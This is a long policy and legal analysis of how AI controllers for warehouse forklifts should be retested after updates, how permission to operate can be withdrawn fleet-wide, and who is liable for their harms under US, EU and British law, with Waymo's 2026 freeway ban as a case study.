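A fixed model switched on after two years in storage will produce the same commands from the same inputs as before. It also won't improve by working alongside good drivers unless its developer retrains it. Most of the reasons for periodically checking human operators therefore don't apply, but the inputs, the machine and the model itself can all change.

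| Trigger | Human driver | AI controller |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the last check | Skills may fade and bad habits form | Check for wear and changes nobody reported |
| Near miss | Retrain the driver | Look for the same fault in every copy |
| Failed evaluation | Retrain on the weak topics | Remove the task until a corrected version passes |
| New machine type | Train on the differences | Repeat every test that depends on the body |
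| New stock or layout | Brief the driver | Stage tests with the new stock or layout |
| Software update | No close equivalent | Compare the versions, then repeat selected tests |
| New standing instructions | A briefing from the manager | Test them as an update |

Sensors wear and move out of position. If a knock turns a forklift's camera by one degree, an object 4 metres away appears about 7 centimetres from where the controller expects it, and the truck could drive a fork into the side of a pallet. An integrator could guard against this cheaply by fixing a printed target beside the charger. If the target appears in the wrong place, conventional software keeps the truck parked until a technician has checked the camera.

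Changes to standing instructions are easier to overlook because they don't change the version number. A manager might tell a language-model planner to clear the loading doors before 6 a.m. even if other jobs have to wait. The truck could then start leaving pallets in the aisles, even though its software is the same. The employer should record the exact instructions in the acceptance and limit who can edit them.

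An agent's performance may decline slowly without ever causing an obvious incident. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests watching for longer task times, repeated replanning, poorer grasps and more frequent human help. A truck that needed help twice a week in March and nine times a week in June should be checked, even if every request was harmless. A yearly check would still be useful for catching changes that these figures don't show, such as pickers starting to take a shortcut between the racks.

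### Which tests to repeat after an update

An update that trains an AI controller on one task can also change how it does another, because a neural network uses many of the same internal numbers for different tasks. Engineers call it catastrophic forgetting when the network loses an old skill this way.

Suppose version 4.2 of a controller places 97% of pallets correctly, both overall and among those in reflective wrapping. Version 4.3, which the developer trained to read a new supplier's labels, places 98% of ordinary pallets correctly but only 92% of reflective ones. If reflective pallets make up 5% of lifts, the average rises to 97.7% even though the failure rate for reflective pallets has risen from 3% to 8%. This is why *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against releasing an update merely because its average score is better.

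With ordinary software, engineers can often trace which functions depend on the part they changed and test only those. They can do some of this with an AI controller built from separate parts. If the developer changes only the planner, earlier results from fork alignment tests may still hold, as long as the new planner sends the same kinds of command. If the controller is a single network, engineers can't reliably trace the effects of a change, so the tester has to look for them in the controller's behaviour.

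A tester can compare the old and new versions of a controller by running both on the same saved cases. Suppose the old version fails 60 of 2,000 simulated lifts and the new one fails 40. The new version may have fixed 50 of the old failures and introduced 30 others. Those 30 matter more than the net gain of 20, because nobody at the warehouse expects them. If 22 of the 30 involve reflective wrapping, the tester should try the new version on a real truck with reflective pallets. The saved cases have to run in a simulator that responds to the controller, because a recorded video can't show what would have happened after a different movement.

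The tester should also repeat two other sets of tests, whatever the comparison finds. The first covers the failures that could do the most harm, such as raising a load over someone or blocking a fire door. The second is a random selection of the remaining tests, to catch effects that nobody predicted. If the random tests reveal several new failures, the developer has misjudged how much of the agent's behavior the update affects, and a full evaluation is safer.

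Frequent updates also limit the safety claims that operating hours can support. A fleet of 1,000 trucks, each running 5,000 hours a year, completes 1.25 million hours between quarterly updates. If those hours pass without a death, the 3/*n* rule supports a claim of no more than one death per 417,000 hours, about 50 times the estimated rate for human drivers. Unless some evidence carries over between versions, the fleet can never show a death rate close to the human one, however many years it runs. But refusing updates would leave known faults and security holes in place, so it is better to make fewer, better-documented changes and show which earlier results still apply.

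### Approving changes in advance

Medical device regulation offers one way to avoid requiring a full approval for every update. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes along with its application to sell an AI-enabled device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each.

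A 2022 law gives the FDA this power and lets it require the manufacturer to notify people if a device stops working as intended under the plan. In the December 2024 text of its guidance, the FDA says test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary of the current version, adds that changes must stay within the device's intended use. It also says manufacturers should check for damage to functions they did not mean to change and set criteria for restoring the old version.

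Another FDA rule guards against gradual drift. Manufacturers can get many devices approved by showing that they are equivalent to an earlier one. If the earlier device has a change plan, the new device must be compared with the version the FDA authorized before any changes under that plan. Without this rule, a series of small changes could make later products very different from anything the FDA had examined, much as comparing each 737 only with its predecessor could hide the total change.

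A forklift plan might let the developer retrain the controller on new labels and pallet colours. It could require that scores on each family of tests fall by no more than one percentage point, that the new version run on ten supervised trucks for a week, and that all ten return to the old version if requests for help double. New machine types, higher speeds and new tasks would fall outside the plan. So would replacing the whole model, which developers of general-purpose models often want to do, because it changes everything at once. In the United States no agency currently approves AI forklift controllers, so the plan would have to be part of a contract with the employer.

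Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a substantial modification to a machine, whether physical or digital, takes on the manufacturer's duties for that machine. A change counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and the machine then needs either new protective devices that alter its safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength.

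Many AI updates would probably fall outside this definition. Updates that a manufacturer lists in advance are planned. If version 4.3 misplaces reflective pallets, the remedy is to retrain it rather than add a guard, so the change may not qualify even if nobody planned it. The rule is better suited to an integrator who raises a truck's top speed and then needs a longer protective field. An employer can learn very little from it about which tests to repeat after a model update.

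### Waymo and California's freeways

A regulator can withdraw only part of an automated driver's permission. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from driving on freeways without a human driver. Three of its cars had entered a closed construction area on US Route 101, and another appeared to try to get past police who were slowing traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective actions. The new ban stays until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work.

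The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the construction-site incidents had involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Both statements can be true, because road workers inside a closed lane rely on drivers to stay out, and three cars entering the same closure is a serious warning even if none hits anyone.

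The California DMV barred Waymo's cars from freeways but let them keep working on local roads, a much narrower restriction than the state's 2023 suspension of Cruise's driverless permits. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) explains that the DMV attached the restriction to permits Waymo already held for deployment and driverless testing. The order applied only in California, but Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. That was sensible, since construction zones in Phoenix present much the same problem as those in California.

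On 20 November Waymo also issued a recall covering closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic. Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company can do this through a software update, so the cars stay in service. Updates make correction fast, but the incidents after May suggest that installing one is weak evidence that it works. A certifier should ask to see the new version handle closures that differ from those in the incident reports.

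A warehouse's AI controller has no such permit to restrict, so the employer, integrator and developer would have to agree beforehand on who can withdraw permission and how.

### A near miss in the racking

Suppose the developer released version 4.3 without testing it on reflective wrapping. Two days later, a driverless reach truck places a pallet of paint in reflective wrapping on a shelf 6 metres up, with the pallet's front edge hanging over the aisle. A tin slides off and lands where a picker was standing a minute before. The safety-rated layer does not stop the truck because nobody is inside the truck's protective field.

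The supervisor stops the truck, closes the aisle and gets a qualified driver to secure the pallet. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also puts protecting people first and preserving evidence second. The supervisor should save the images, commands, software version and current instructions before the truck overwrites them, and note any recent repairs. If the clocks are synchronized, an engineer can then tell whether the controller commanded the wrong position or the forks failed to reach the right one.

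The supervisor also tells the people on shift and whoever signed the acceptance. The signer tells the integrator and developer the same day. US employers must report a work-related death to OSHA within 8 hours, and a hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours. They don't have to report near misses, so other warehouses running version 4.3 may not hear about one until someone is hurt, unless their contracts require notice.

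The fault could be a loose camera on one truck or a bad update to the model, and the engineers think the two are equally likely. To find out which it is, they repeat the lift on the warehouse's other driverless truck, after hours and with the aisle empty. If the model is at fault and misplaces one reflective pallet in 20, it still has a 36% chance of completing 20 lifts without a mistake. Twenty clean lifts therefore reduce the probability that the model is at fault only from 50% to 26%, and about 60 are needed to reduce it to 4%.

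The developer shouldn't wait for that answer before telling every warehouse using version 4.3 to stop giving the trucks reflective pallets. Each warehouse should identify these pallets from its stock records, because the controller's cameras may be at fault. If the engineers later trace the problem to a loose camera on one truck, the developer can lift the restriction elsewhere. In this example, the other truck makes the same mistake on its 14th lift, so the restriction stays.

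### Getting each truck to a safe state

Withdrawing permission differs from an emergency stop because, as Gill-Lakhowal points out, a safe action can still be unauthorized. When permission is withdrawn, a forklift with empty forks can drive to a marked bay, and one carrying a pallet near the floor can put it down. A forklift with a pallet half on a high shelf has to wait for a qualified driver, who may let it finish under supervision.

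Raised loads are much easier to deal with when the order withdrawing permission is narrow. If 1,000 trucks each spend a tenth of their time with a load raised, an order to stop them all catches about 100 in that position. An order covering only reflective pallets, which make up 5% of lifts, catches about five. Each truck's employer then needs someone nearby who can deal with the load, and a complete stop could leave 100 loads waiting at once.

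Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing these exits by withdrawing authorization at random points and comparing the result with the approved plan. Random tests alone may miss the most awkward moments. At 20 lifts an hour, each lift takes three minutes, and the pallet may be half on the shelf for only four seconds. About four in 200 random withdrawals would fall within those seconds, so that moment needs extra tests. The tester should also measure how long the withdrawal order takes to reach the motors.

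A truck that has lost its wireless connection won't receive an order withdrawing its permission. One solution is to have permission expire unless the truck renews it every ten minutes. A disconnected truck would then work for at most ten more minutes before following its approved exit procedure. But a long network failure would stop every truck, including those working properly. A warehouse with poor coverage might use a longer renewal period for simple jobs and a shorter one for work on high shelves.

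### Returning to work

Reinstalling version 4.2 may be the quickest fix, because it already has a test record with reflective pallets. That record still applies if the cameras, instructions and stock have not changed since. Version 4.2 cannot read the new labels, but people could handle the pallets that carry them for a while.

If the developer instead produces version 4.4, it should test the new version on reflective pallets at several heights, other shiny surfaces and a random sample of unrelated tasks. The developer would need about 3,000 lifts of reflective pallets without a misplacement to support a claim that the controller misplaces fewer than one in 1,000. Ten trucks, each making 20 lifts an hour, could do that in 15 hours, although lifts at one site would be weaker evidence than lifts spread across several. The employer would then let the controller handle reflective pallets on low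 shelves under supervision before allowing it to work at 6 metres again.

### What it costs to stop a fleet

OSHA could leave the timing of a driver's retraining to the employer partly because taking one driver off a truck costs little. With an AI controller, both the cost of stopping and the possible harm from continuing are greater. If the controller runs 1,000 trucks for 14 hours a day each, and replacing that work costs $40 an hour per truck, stopping them all costs $560,000 a day. The real figure would probably be higher, because many warehouses would have no spare trucks or drivers and would miss deliveries.

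Now suppose there is a 25% chance that all the trucks share a dangerous fault, and value each death avoided at $13 million, close to the figure US transport regulators use. A complete stop is then worth its cost only if the fault, if present, would kill someone at least every six days or so. Stopping only the handling of reflective pallets costs $28,000 a day, which is worthwhile if the fault would kill someone at least every 116 days or so. This calculation ignores injuries, damage and the risks that replacement drivers bring, so it shouldn't decide a real case. But it shows why a developer should be able to remove one task from every truck within minutes. Otherwise, the only choices are an expensive complete stop or carrying on as before.

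A complete stop is still the right first response when nobody can identify which tasks are affected, or when trucks have started failing to respond to people. Both the developer and an employer in its busiest week have a financial reason to call such an incident local. They could reduce the temptation by specifying in their contract beforehand what triggers a restriction. For example, two similar dangerous misplacements on different trucks within a week might restrict the task everywhere until someone outside the developer has reviewed the evidence.

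Fleet-wide withdrawal also gives employers a new reason to worry about drivers losing their skills. A warehouse that has used driverless trucks for two years may still employ people with valid forklift records who have hardly driven in that time. If the controller loses its permission, those people will have to take over high lifts at short notice. A rule like the one for pilots would suit them better than a three-year evaluation. Each reserve driver could do a few supervised high lifts every 90 days in the kind of truck they would have to use.

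## Who is liable when an AI controller causes harm

Withdrawing an AI controller's permission to operate protects people from future injuries, but anyone it has already hurt needs money for medical bills and lost wages, and has to find a person or company that owes it. That is usually the driver's employer if a human was driving, but if software was driving, it depends much more on the country, the evidence and even the date the truck was sold.

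### When a human driver causes the injury

Suppose a forklift driver glances at a phone and drops a load on a visitor. The visitor can usually sue the driver's employer under vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for their employees' negligence at work even if the employer hired and trained carefully. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. Courts judge this partly by industry standards and by whether the harm was foreseeable, according to Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for AI agents. The visitor only has to prove that the driver was careless for a few seconds, without showing any fault in how the company is run.

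Employers can also be liable for their own negligence, such as hiring a driver with a record of drinking at work, skipping the training on a new truck, or giving the keys to someone they knew couldn't drive safely. US courts call the last of these negligent entrustment. Regulators can also fine the employer, though none of that money goes to the injured visitor. In 2025 OSHA could fine an employer up to $16,550 for a serious violation, such as letting an untrained person drive, and up to $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one.

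The rules are different if the load falls on one of the driver's colleagues. Nearly all US states require employers to have workers' compensation, which pays medical costs and part of an injured employee's wages whoever was at fault. The employee usually can't sue the employer. In an order published by Justia, a federal court hearing a case against the supermarket chain Safeway described this as a "compensation bargain", in which employees get faster and more certain payment but give up the larger damages a court might award. The bargain has exceptions, and it doesn't stop the employee from suing other companies, such as the truck's manufacturer.

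### What an operator's certificate proves in court

A forklift certificate is evidence that the employer took care over training, so it helps the employer defend against claims of negligent training or entrustment. It doesn't give the employer immunity, and it is no defence to vicarious liability, because the employer is liable when a driver carelessly drops a load, whether or not the driver is certified.

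Lacking a required certificate can hurt an employer's legal defense more than having one helps it. Many US courts treat breaking a safety rule as negligence in itself, or as strong evidence of it, if the breach helped cause the accident. Following the rule doesn't prove that the employer was careful, because a safety rule usually sets only a minimum. The federal law that created OSHA also doesn't change employers' liability for injuries under other laws.

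### When the driver is software

An AI controller is not an employee, and nobody can sue it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Vicarious liability therefore does not obviously cover the controller's own mistakes. It still covers mistakes by the people who supervise or work on the controller, such as a supervisor who ignores a warning or a technician who installs a camera badly.

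This could leave some injured people worse off. Suppose a human driver and an AI controller each leave one pallet in 50,000 hanging over an aisle. When the driver does it through carelessness, the employer has to pay for any injury. When the controller does it, the developer may have tested it thoroughly and the warehouse may have followed every instruction. In that case, nobody may have been careless, and in many US states the controller may not be legally defective if nobody could have built a safer one at a reasonable cost.

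An old rule may help injured people prove negligence in some cases. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, and an English court held that the accident was itself evidence of negligence. US courts still reason this way, but traditionally only when the defendant controlled whatever caused the injury. No single company has that control over an AI-driven truck, because the warehouse operator manages the aisle, the integrator chose the cameras, and the developer can change the software overnight. Interface calls this the "many hands" problem and warns that companies at the end of the supply chain often bear too much of the legal burden because they have less power in contract negotiations.

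When an AI controller replaces a human driver, claims tend to shift from the driver's negligence to product liability and the employer's own negligence. A US product claim usually alleges that an item differed from its intended design, that the design was unsafe, or that the warnings were inadequate. Every copy of a model is the same, so a claim about the model will usually concern its design or warnings.

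### A pallet falls on a visiting lorry driver

Suppose an integrator puts its own brand on a driverless reach truck that uses a separate developer's controller, and sells the truck to a warehouse company. Overnight, the developer installs version 4.3, which performs better than version 4.2 overall but worse on pallets with reflective wrapping, misplacing 8% of them.

Two days later, the truck leaves a reflective pallet hanging over the edge of a shelf 6 metres up. A remote operator who works for the developer gets a prompt asking whether to continue, and presses "yes". The pallet falls and breaks the shoulder of a haulage company's lorry driver, who is waiting in the aisle for a signature. The safety-rated layer doesn't intervene because the lorry driver is outside the truck's protective field.

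### The lorry driver's claims in the United States

The haulage company's workers' compensation insurer pays the lorry driver first. The driver can't sue the haulage company, but can usually sue the warehouse company, the integrator and the developer. If any of them pays damages, the insurer will normally recover what it has spent.

The warehouse company might still avoid the claim in some states. In *Young v. ByteDance Inc* (2022), a federal judge in California dismissed a suit that workers had brought against TikTok and its parent company instead of their own employers. The judge held that the workers' compensation bar still applied, and that the workers had not adequately argued an exception for companies that keep control of the work. The warehouse company could try the same defence if it had hired the haulage company as a contractor. The lorry driver would reply that the warehouse company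 controlled both the truck and the aisle. The defence would be much weaker if a supplier had hired the haulage company.

To prove negligence, the lorry driver would want the warehouse's acceptance record, its policy on updates and its rules for visitors. OSHA's forklift standard forbids letting people stand under raised forks, so evidence that the aisle was open would help the lorry driver's case. The lorry driver could also ask why the warehouse let the truck handle reflective pallets before anyone had tested the new version on them.

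Whether skipping that test was negligent depends partly on who could reasonably have done it. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand suggested that failing to take a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident it would prevent, and *L* the loss. Suppose testing reflective pallets costs $20,000, and without the test there is a 10% chance that the fault injures someone somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 trucks, at an average loss of $600,000. The expected loss is $60,000, so the developer should have run the test. A warehouse with two of those trucks has an expected loss of only $120, so it could reasonably leave a $20,000 test to the developer. A chain across the aisle costs very little, though, and would protect visitors from other falling loads too.

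The lorry driver could argue that the developer already had a safer design in version 4.2. The developer would answer that version 4.3 misplaces fewer pallets in total. The lorry driver could then argue that the developer should have kept using the old version for reflective pallets, or at least warned its customers. The warning claim is probably the easier of the two, especially if the developer's test results showed the problem. The integrator could be liable for selling a defective truck, or for approving the update without checking it.

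Vicarious liability applies again to the remote operator's mistake, because the operator is the developer's employee. The lorry driver would need evidence of what was on the operator's screen and how long the operator had to answer. Suppose the operator covers 50 trucks, each making 20 lifts an hour, and one lift in 20 produces a query. A query then arrives every 72 seconds, and the developer's staffing may be more negligent than the operator's mistake. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Developers also have an awkward incentive to remove remote operators, because doing so would remove one of the easier ways to sue them.

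A 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University is suing Starship Technologies over a delivery robot that allegedly reversed into her in 2023, knocked her down, and hit her again while she was on the ground (Carey, 2026, *Lawsuit says Arizona University Employee Struck, Hurt by Food Delivery Robot*). She alleges both that the robot was defective and that the Starship employee monitoring it failed to "exercise control". Starship blames her own negligence, earlier injuries and a third party. A New Jersey cyclist also plans to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company over a collision with a robot (Cortright, 2026, *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*).

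If the pallet had hit one of the warehouse company's own pickers, workers' compensation would probably have barred a claim against the company. Tesla has used this defence against Peter Hinterdobler, a former robotics technician who is seeking $51 million from Tesla and the robot maker Fanuc. Manufacturing Dive reports that Hinterdobler was helping to take apart an industrial robot in 2023 when its arm allegedly released without warning and knocked him unconscious. He believes Tesla has video of the accident and says it has refused to let him see it. The case shows how an employer can hold evidence that an injured worker needs to sue anyone else, although it doesn't involve a learned controller.

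US courts have heard few cases about harm caused by AI controllers. Researchers cited by Manufacturing Dive found only 77 robot accidents, with 93 injuries, in OSHA data for 2015 to 2022.

An injured person who wins in court may not collect the full award. Suppose a jury awards the lorry driver $600,000 and assigns 60% of the fault to the developer, 15% to the integrator and 25% to the warehouse company. In some states each defendant pays only its own share, so if the developer is bankrupt and pays nothing, the lorry driver gets $240,000. Other states let an injured person collect the whole sum from one defendant in at least some cases.

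Two federal bills introduced in 2025 would change some of this. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law. That would settle whether software counts as a product, which US courts have not decided consistently. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would give developers some protection from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their AI, if the developers publish information about how it works. A driverless truck has no such professional in charge, so the RISE Act probably wouldn't apply to one.

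### The claims in the European Union

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) gives the lorry driver a simpler claim, but it covers only products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must put the directive into national law by that date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

The directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on the truck or in the cloud. Even without proof of negligence, the developer would be liable for a defective component and the integrator for the whole truck. The lorry driver could collect the full compensation from either, and the one that paid could then seek repayment from the other. A contract can't limit what they owe the lorry driver. If the developer is a small company, though, the integrator may have agreed not to seek repayment from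 it.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Version 4.3 of the controller is not defective merely because version 4.2 handled reflective pallets better. But according to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm it causes.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. The directive removes this defence if the defect results from a software update within the manufacturer's control, or from a failure to supply updates needed for safety. The developer supplied version 4.3, so it could not use this defence, and neither could the integrator if it had authorised the update. Either could still argue that the defect was impossible to discover given the scientific knowledge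 at the time, but that would be hard to maintain if a few hundred test lifts would have revealed it. Some member states may also restrict this second defence.

Once the lorry driver has presented a plausible case, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form. If a company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the truck broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the harm. A truck leaving a pallet hanging over an aisle might well be an example of such a malfunction. If a case is too technical for the claimant to prove in the ordinary way, showing that a defect was likely can be enough. The companies may rebut any of these presumptions.

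The directive covers much less of the warehouse company's loss, because it compensates only individuals and excludes property used solely for business. The company couldn't claim for the smashed stock or a damaged shelf. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will be liable without fault for injuries but not for financial losses.

The warehouse company is not normally a manufacturer under the directive. It would become one if it substantially modified the truck outside the manufacturer's control, or if it developed the controller for its own use, as a large logistics company might. Otherwise, the lorry driver can't rely on the directive and has to prove under national law that the warehouse company was negligent.

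A 1985 directive continues to apply to trucks already in warehouses on 9 December 2026. It has no comparable disclosure rules and lets a manufacturer argue that the defect arose after the sale, as it does when a bad update causes it. The new rules would apply to a truck if an update substantially modified it, but many AI updates won't meet the Machinery Regulation's definition of a substantial modification. The lorry driver could argue that version 4.3 is itself a product, first supplied after the deadline. Courts have not yet decided this question, which could affect trucks sold in 2026 until their ten-year liability period ends in 2036.

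The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would also have helped with negligence claims. It would have made evidence easier to get and let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused the harm. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* records that the Commission dropped it in October 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree. The proposal might not have helped the lorry driver much anyway, because its disclosure rules were for "high-risk" AI, and a forklift controller may fall outside that category.

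Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about reviving the proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari said that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act is mostly about preventing harm, and it gives an injured lorry driver no right to compensation. The case for new rules is stronger where the product liability directive doesn't apply, particularly for companies that use AI systems they didn't make.

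### The claims in Britain

British employees can sue their own employers, who must carry insurance for such claims under the *Employers' Liability (Compulsory Insurance) Act 1969*. If a third party's fault makes an employer's equipment defective and this injures an employee, the *Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969* treats the injury as also caused by the employer's negligence. The employee doesn't have to identify the third party, and the employer can't contract out of this liability.

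This would be very useful to one of the warehouse's own pickers. The picker would have to show that the truck was defective and that someone, perhaps the developer or integrator, was at fault, but not that the warehouse company had been careless. The Act defines equipment to include "any plant and machinery", and a bad software update would probably count as a defect in the truck.

The Act doesn't help the lorry driver, who works for the haulage company and was hurt by the warehouse company's truck. The driver would have to prove that the warehouse company or its staff were negligent, or sue the integrator and developer. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but it is based on the EU's old rules. It is unclear whether it covers software on its own, and a producer can argue that the defect didn't exist when it supplied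 the truck. The driver could therefore have a worse chance of compensation than a warehouse employee hurt by the same truck.

| Defendant | United States | EU, truck sold after 9 December 2026 | Britain | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Negligence; unsafe design or poor warnings | Liability without fault for the software | Negligence; perhaps the 1987 Act | Test results for both versions; earlier complaints |
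| Integrator | Defective truck; careless installation | Liability without fault for the whole truck | Negligence; the 1987 Act | Camera settings; checks before approving the update |
| Warehouse company | Negligence, with possible limits if it hired the haulage company | Negligence under national law | Negligence | Acceptance record; update policy; rules for visitors |
| Remote operator | Negligence, for which the developer is also liable | Much the same, under national law | Much the same | What the screen showed; time to answer; number of trucks |

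In every case, the lorry driver needs someone to save the truck's records before the system overwrites them. Repairing the fault shouldn't count against the developer. US federal courts generally don't allow later safety improvements as proof that a product was defective, and the directive's preamble contains a similar principle for updates. Without such rules, a developer's lawyers might advise delaying version 4.4.

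### Treating the controller as an employee

Some legal scholars would close the gap by extending vicarious liability to software. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Mihailis Diamantis proposes treating an algorithm as a company's employee, for liability purposes only, if the company controls it and benefits from its work. The lorry driver could then sue the warehouse company as if a human employee had been driving the machine.

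A court would still need to decide what counts as carelessness by software. It could ask whether a careful human driver would have left the pallet hanging over the aisle. Ryan Abbott's *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) similarly argues for judging what a computer did rather than how its developer designed it, once the manufacturer has shown that the computer is safer than a person. Comparing the controller to a human driver works well for a dropped pallet, because any trained driver would know not to leave it hanging there. The comparison works less well if the controller mistakes a shadow for a wall and brakes suddenly, because a human driver wouldn't have made that mistake and there is no obvious human standard for it.

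Vicarious liability has never depended on the employer being at fault, so it could apply to a warehouse company that can't see inside its truck's controller or correct it. Employers could reasonably object that they can at least retrain or dismiss a careless driver, but the company still chooses where the truck works and who may stand nearby. It could also try to recover any damages it pays from the developer, if their contract allows it.

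Interface would instead move liability towards developers as AI agents become more autonomous, on a five-level scale. At the lowest levels the user remains largely responsible, and at the highest the developer and provider bear more of the liability. Matching liability to control is sensible, but a single level doesn't describe a warehouse well, because the developer may have complete control over how the forks move while the warehouse company has complete control over the aisle below.

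### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the responsible company pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Interface explains that courts usually reserve this for abnormally dangerous activities, and that it is most useful when it is clear who should be responsible but very hard to prove what they did wrong. Fault is hard to prove with a neural network, since the lorry driver has little chance of explaining why it misjudged the wrapping. But it is less clear who should be responsible when three companies share the work, although a law could name one of them to pay first.

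A stricter rule for AI than for people could discourage warehouses from using safer trucks. Suppose human drivers at a group of warehouses injure ten visitors a year, and six of the visitors can prove carelessness. AI-driven trucks injure seven, and strict liability means all seven get paid. Successful claims rise from six to seven even though injuries fall by three. A legislature could avoid this by applying strict liability to every industrial truck, whether a person or an AI drives it. That would be fairer to the four visitors who currently get nothing, but it would be a much larger change to the law.

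### Compulsory insurance

Neither rule helps if the liable company has no money. Interface suggests having insurers pay victims promptly and then recover the cost from whoever was responsible, as British law on automated vehicles provides. In the lorry driver's case, one insurer would pay for the broken shoulder while the developer, the integrator and the warehouse company argued about the update.

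The required cover has to be realistic. Arizona requires only $10,000 of liability insurance for delivery robots, according to Carey, less than 2% of the lorry driver's $600,000.

Insurers also have a problem with shared faults. Suppose each of 1,000 trucks has a 1% chance a year of causing a $500,000 claim. If the accidents are independent, the insurer expects to pay $5 million a year and will pay more than about $9 million only about once in a century. If instead there is a 1% chance each year that one bad update causes an accident on every truck, the expected cost is still $5 million a year, but a of year with a bad update costs $500 million. In practice, the developer would presumably stop the fleet long before every truck had an accident. To ensure this, an insurer could reasonably make cover depend on staged updates and a tested way to withdraw permission.

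Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. Premiums that rise after an accident reduce this problem, but with a new technology the insurer has few past claims to base them on. Insurers could instead set premiums using near misses, requests for help and test results for each version, if developers agreed to share them.

### What insurers offered in 2026

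Insurers launched new policies for robots in 2026. Ordinary car, property and liability policies often don't cover the risks of humanoids and factory automation, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026). Some US insurers may now exclude more, because Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Warehouses should ask before an accident whether a model that generates movements counts as generative AI.

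In Japan, Tokio Marine & Nichido has begun offering businesses a policy for autonomous robots (Ziegler, 2026, *Japans größter Versicherer für Versicherung für KI-gesteuerte Roboter ein*). It covers repairs to the robot and compensation for people harmed when it malfunctions, and the insurer hopes it will make companies more willing to use robots (이, 2026, *日서 ‘피지컬 AI 로봇 전용 보험’ 나온다…수리비·배상금 보장*). In Britain, Tokio Marine HCC and the broker Adrian Flux launched what they call the country's first household policy for humanoids (O’Hanlon, 2026, *Tokio Marine launches humanoid robot coverage*).

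Pricing by the day is simple and suits a robot on short-term hire. But it reflects risk only roughly for a reach truck, which might make 40 lifts one day and 400 another. A price per lift, with a higher rate for high shelves, would match the risk more closely.

A robot insurance policy doesn't always settle who pays. In *When A Hacked Robot Breaks Something, Which Policy Pays?*, Hinton (2026) interviews Yoav Levy, chief executive of the monitoring company Upstream. Levy points out that an attacker, faulty software or a wrong setting could make a warehouse robot do the same damage, but each cause could involve a different company and a different policy. The point is sound, though Levy has a commercial reason to stress it, since Upstream sells monitoring that would help identify the cause. If the lorry driver's claim depends on whether version 4.3 or a loose camera misplaced the pallet, the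 insurers will need the same records as the engineers.

### Whether certification would shift the blame

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robev and colleagues, 2025) recommends both mandatory certification and clearer liability rules for AI that acts in the physical world. Certification could weaken liability if a certificate protected its holder from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked many state-law claims by an injured patient, because Congress had written a clause limiting the states' power to set different requirements. Congress could write a similar clause for AI controllers, and developers would have good reason to ask for one.

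Supporters of that protection argue that developers need to know what the law expects of them, and that a jury shouldn't second-guess an expert assessor after one accident. This would be more persuasive if the tests were as thorough as those for a heart valve, but an operating test for a forklift controller can cover only a small part of what might go wrong. If passing it ended the developer's liability, the developer would have little financial reason to look for faults outside the test, such as the one with reflective wrapping.

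Even if a certificate grants no legal immunity, it could shift blame onto the wrong company. The developer might point to the warehouse manager's signature on the acceptance and argue that the warehouse company had approved the truck for every pallet in the building. Under the directive, that argument wouldn't reduce what the developer owes the lorry driver, but it could affect how the companies divide the cost. The warehouse company should therefore sign only for what it could check, and the acceptance should state what the developer disclosed about known failures.

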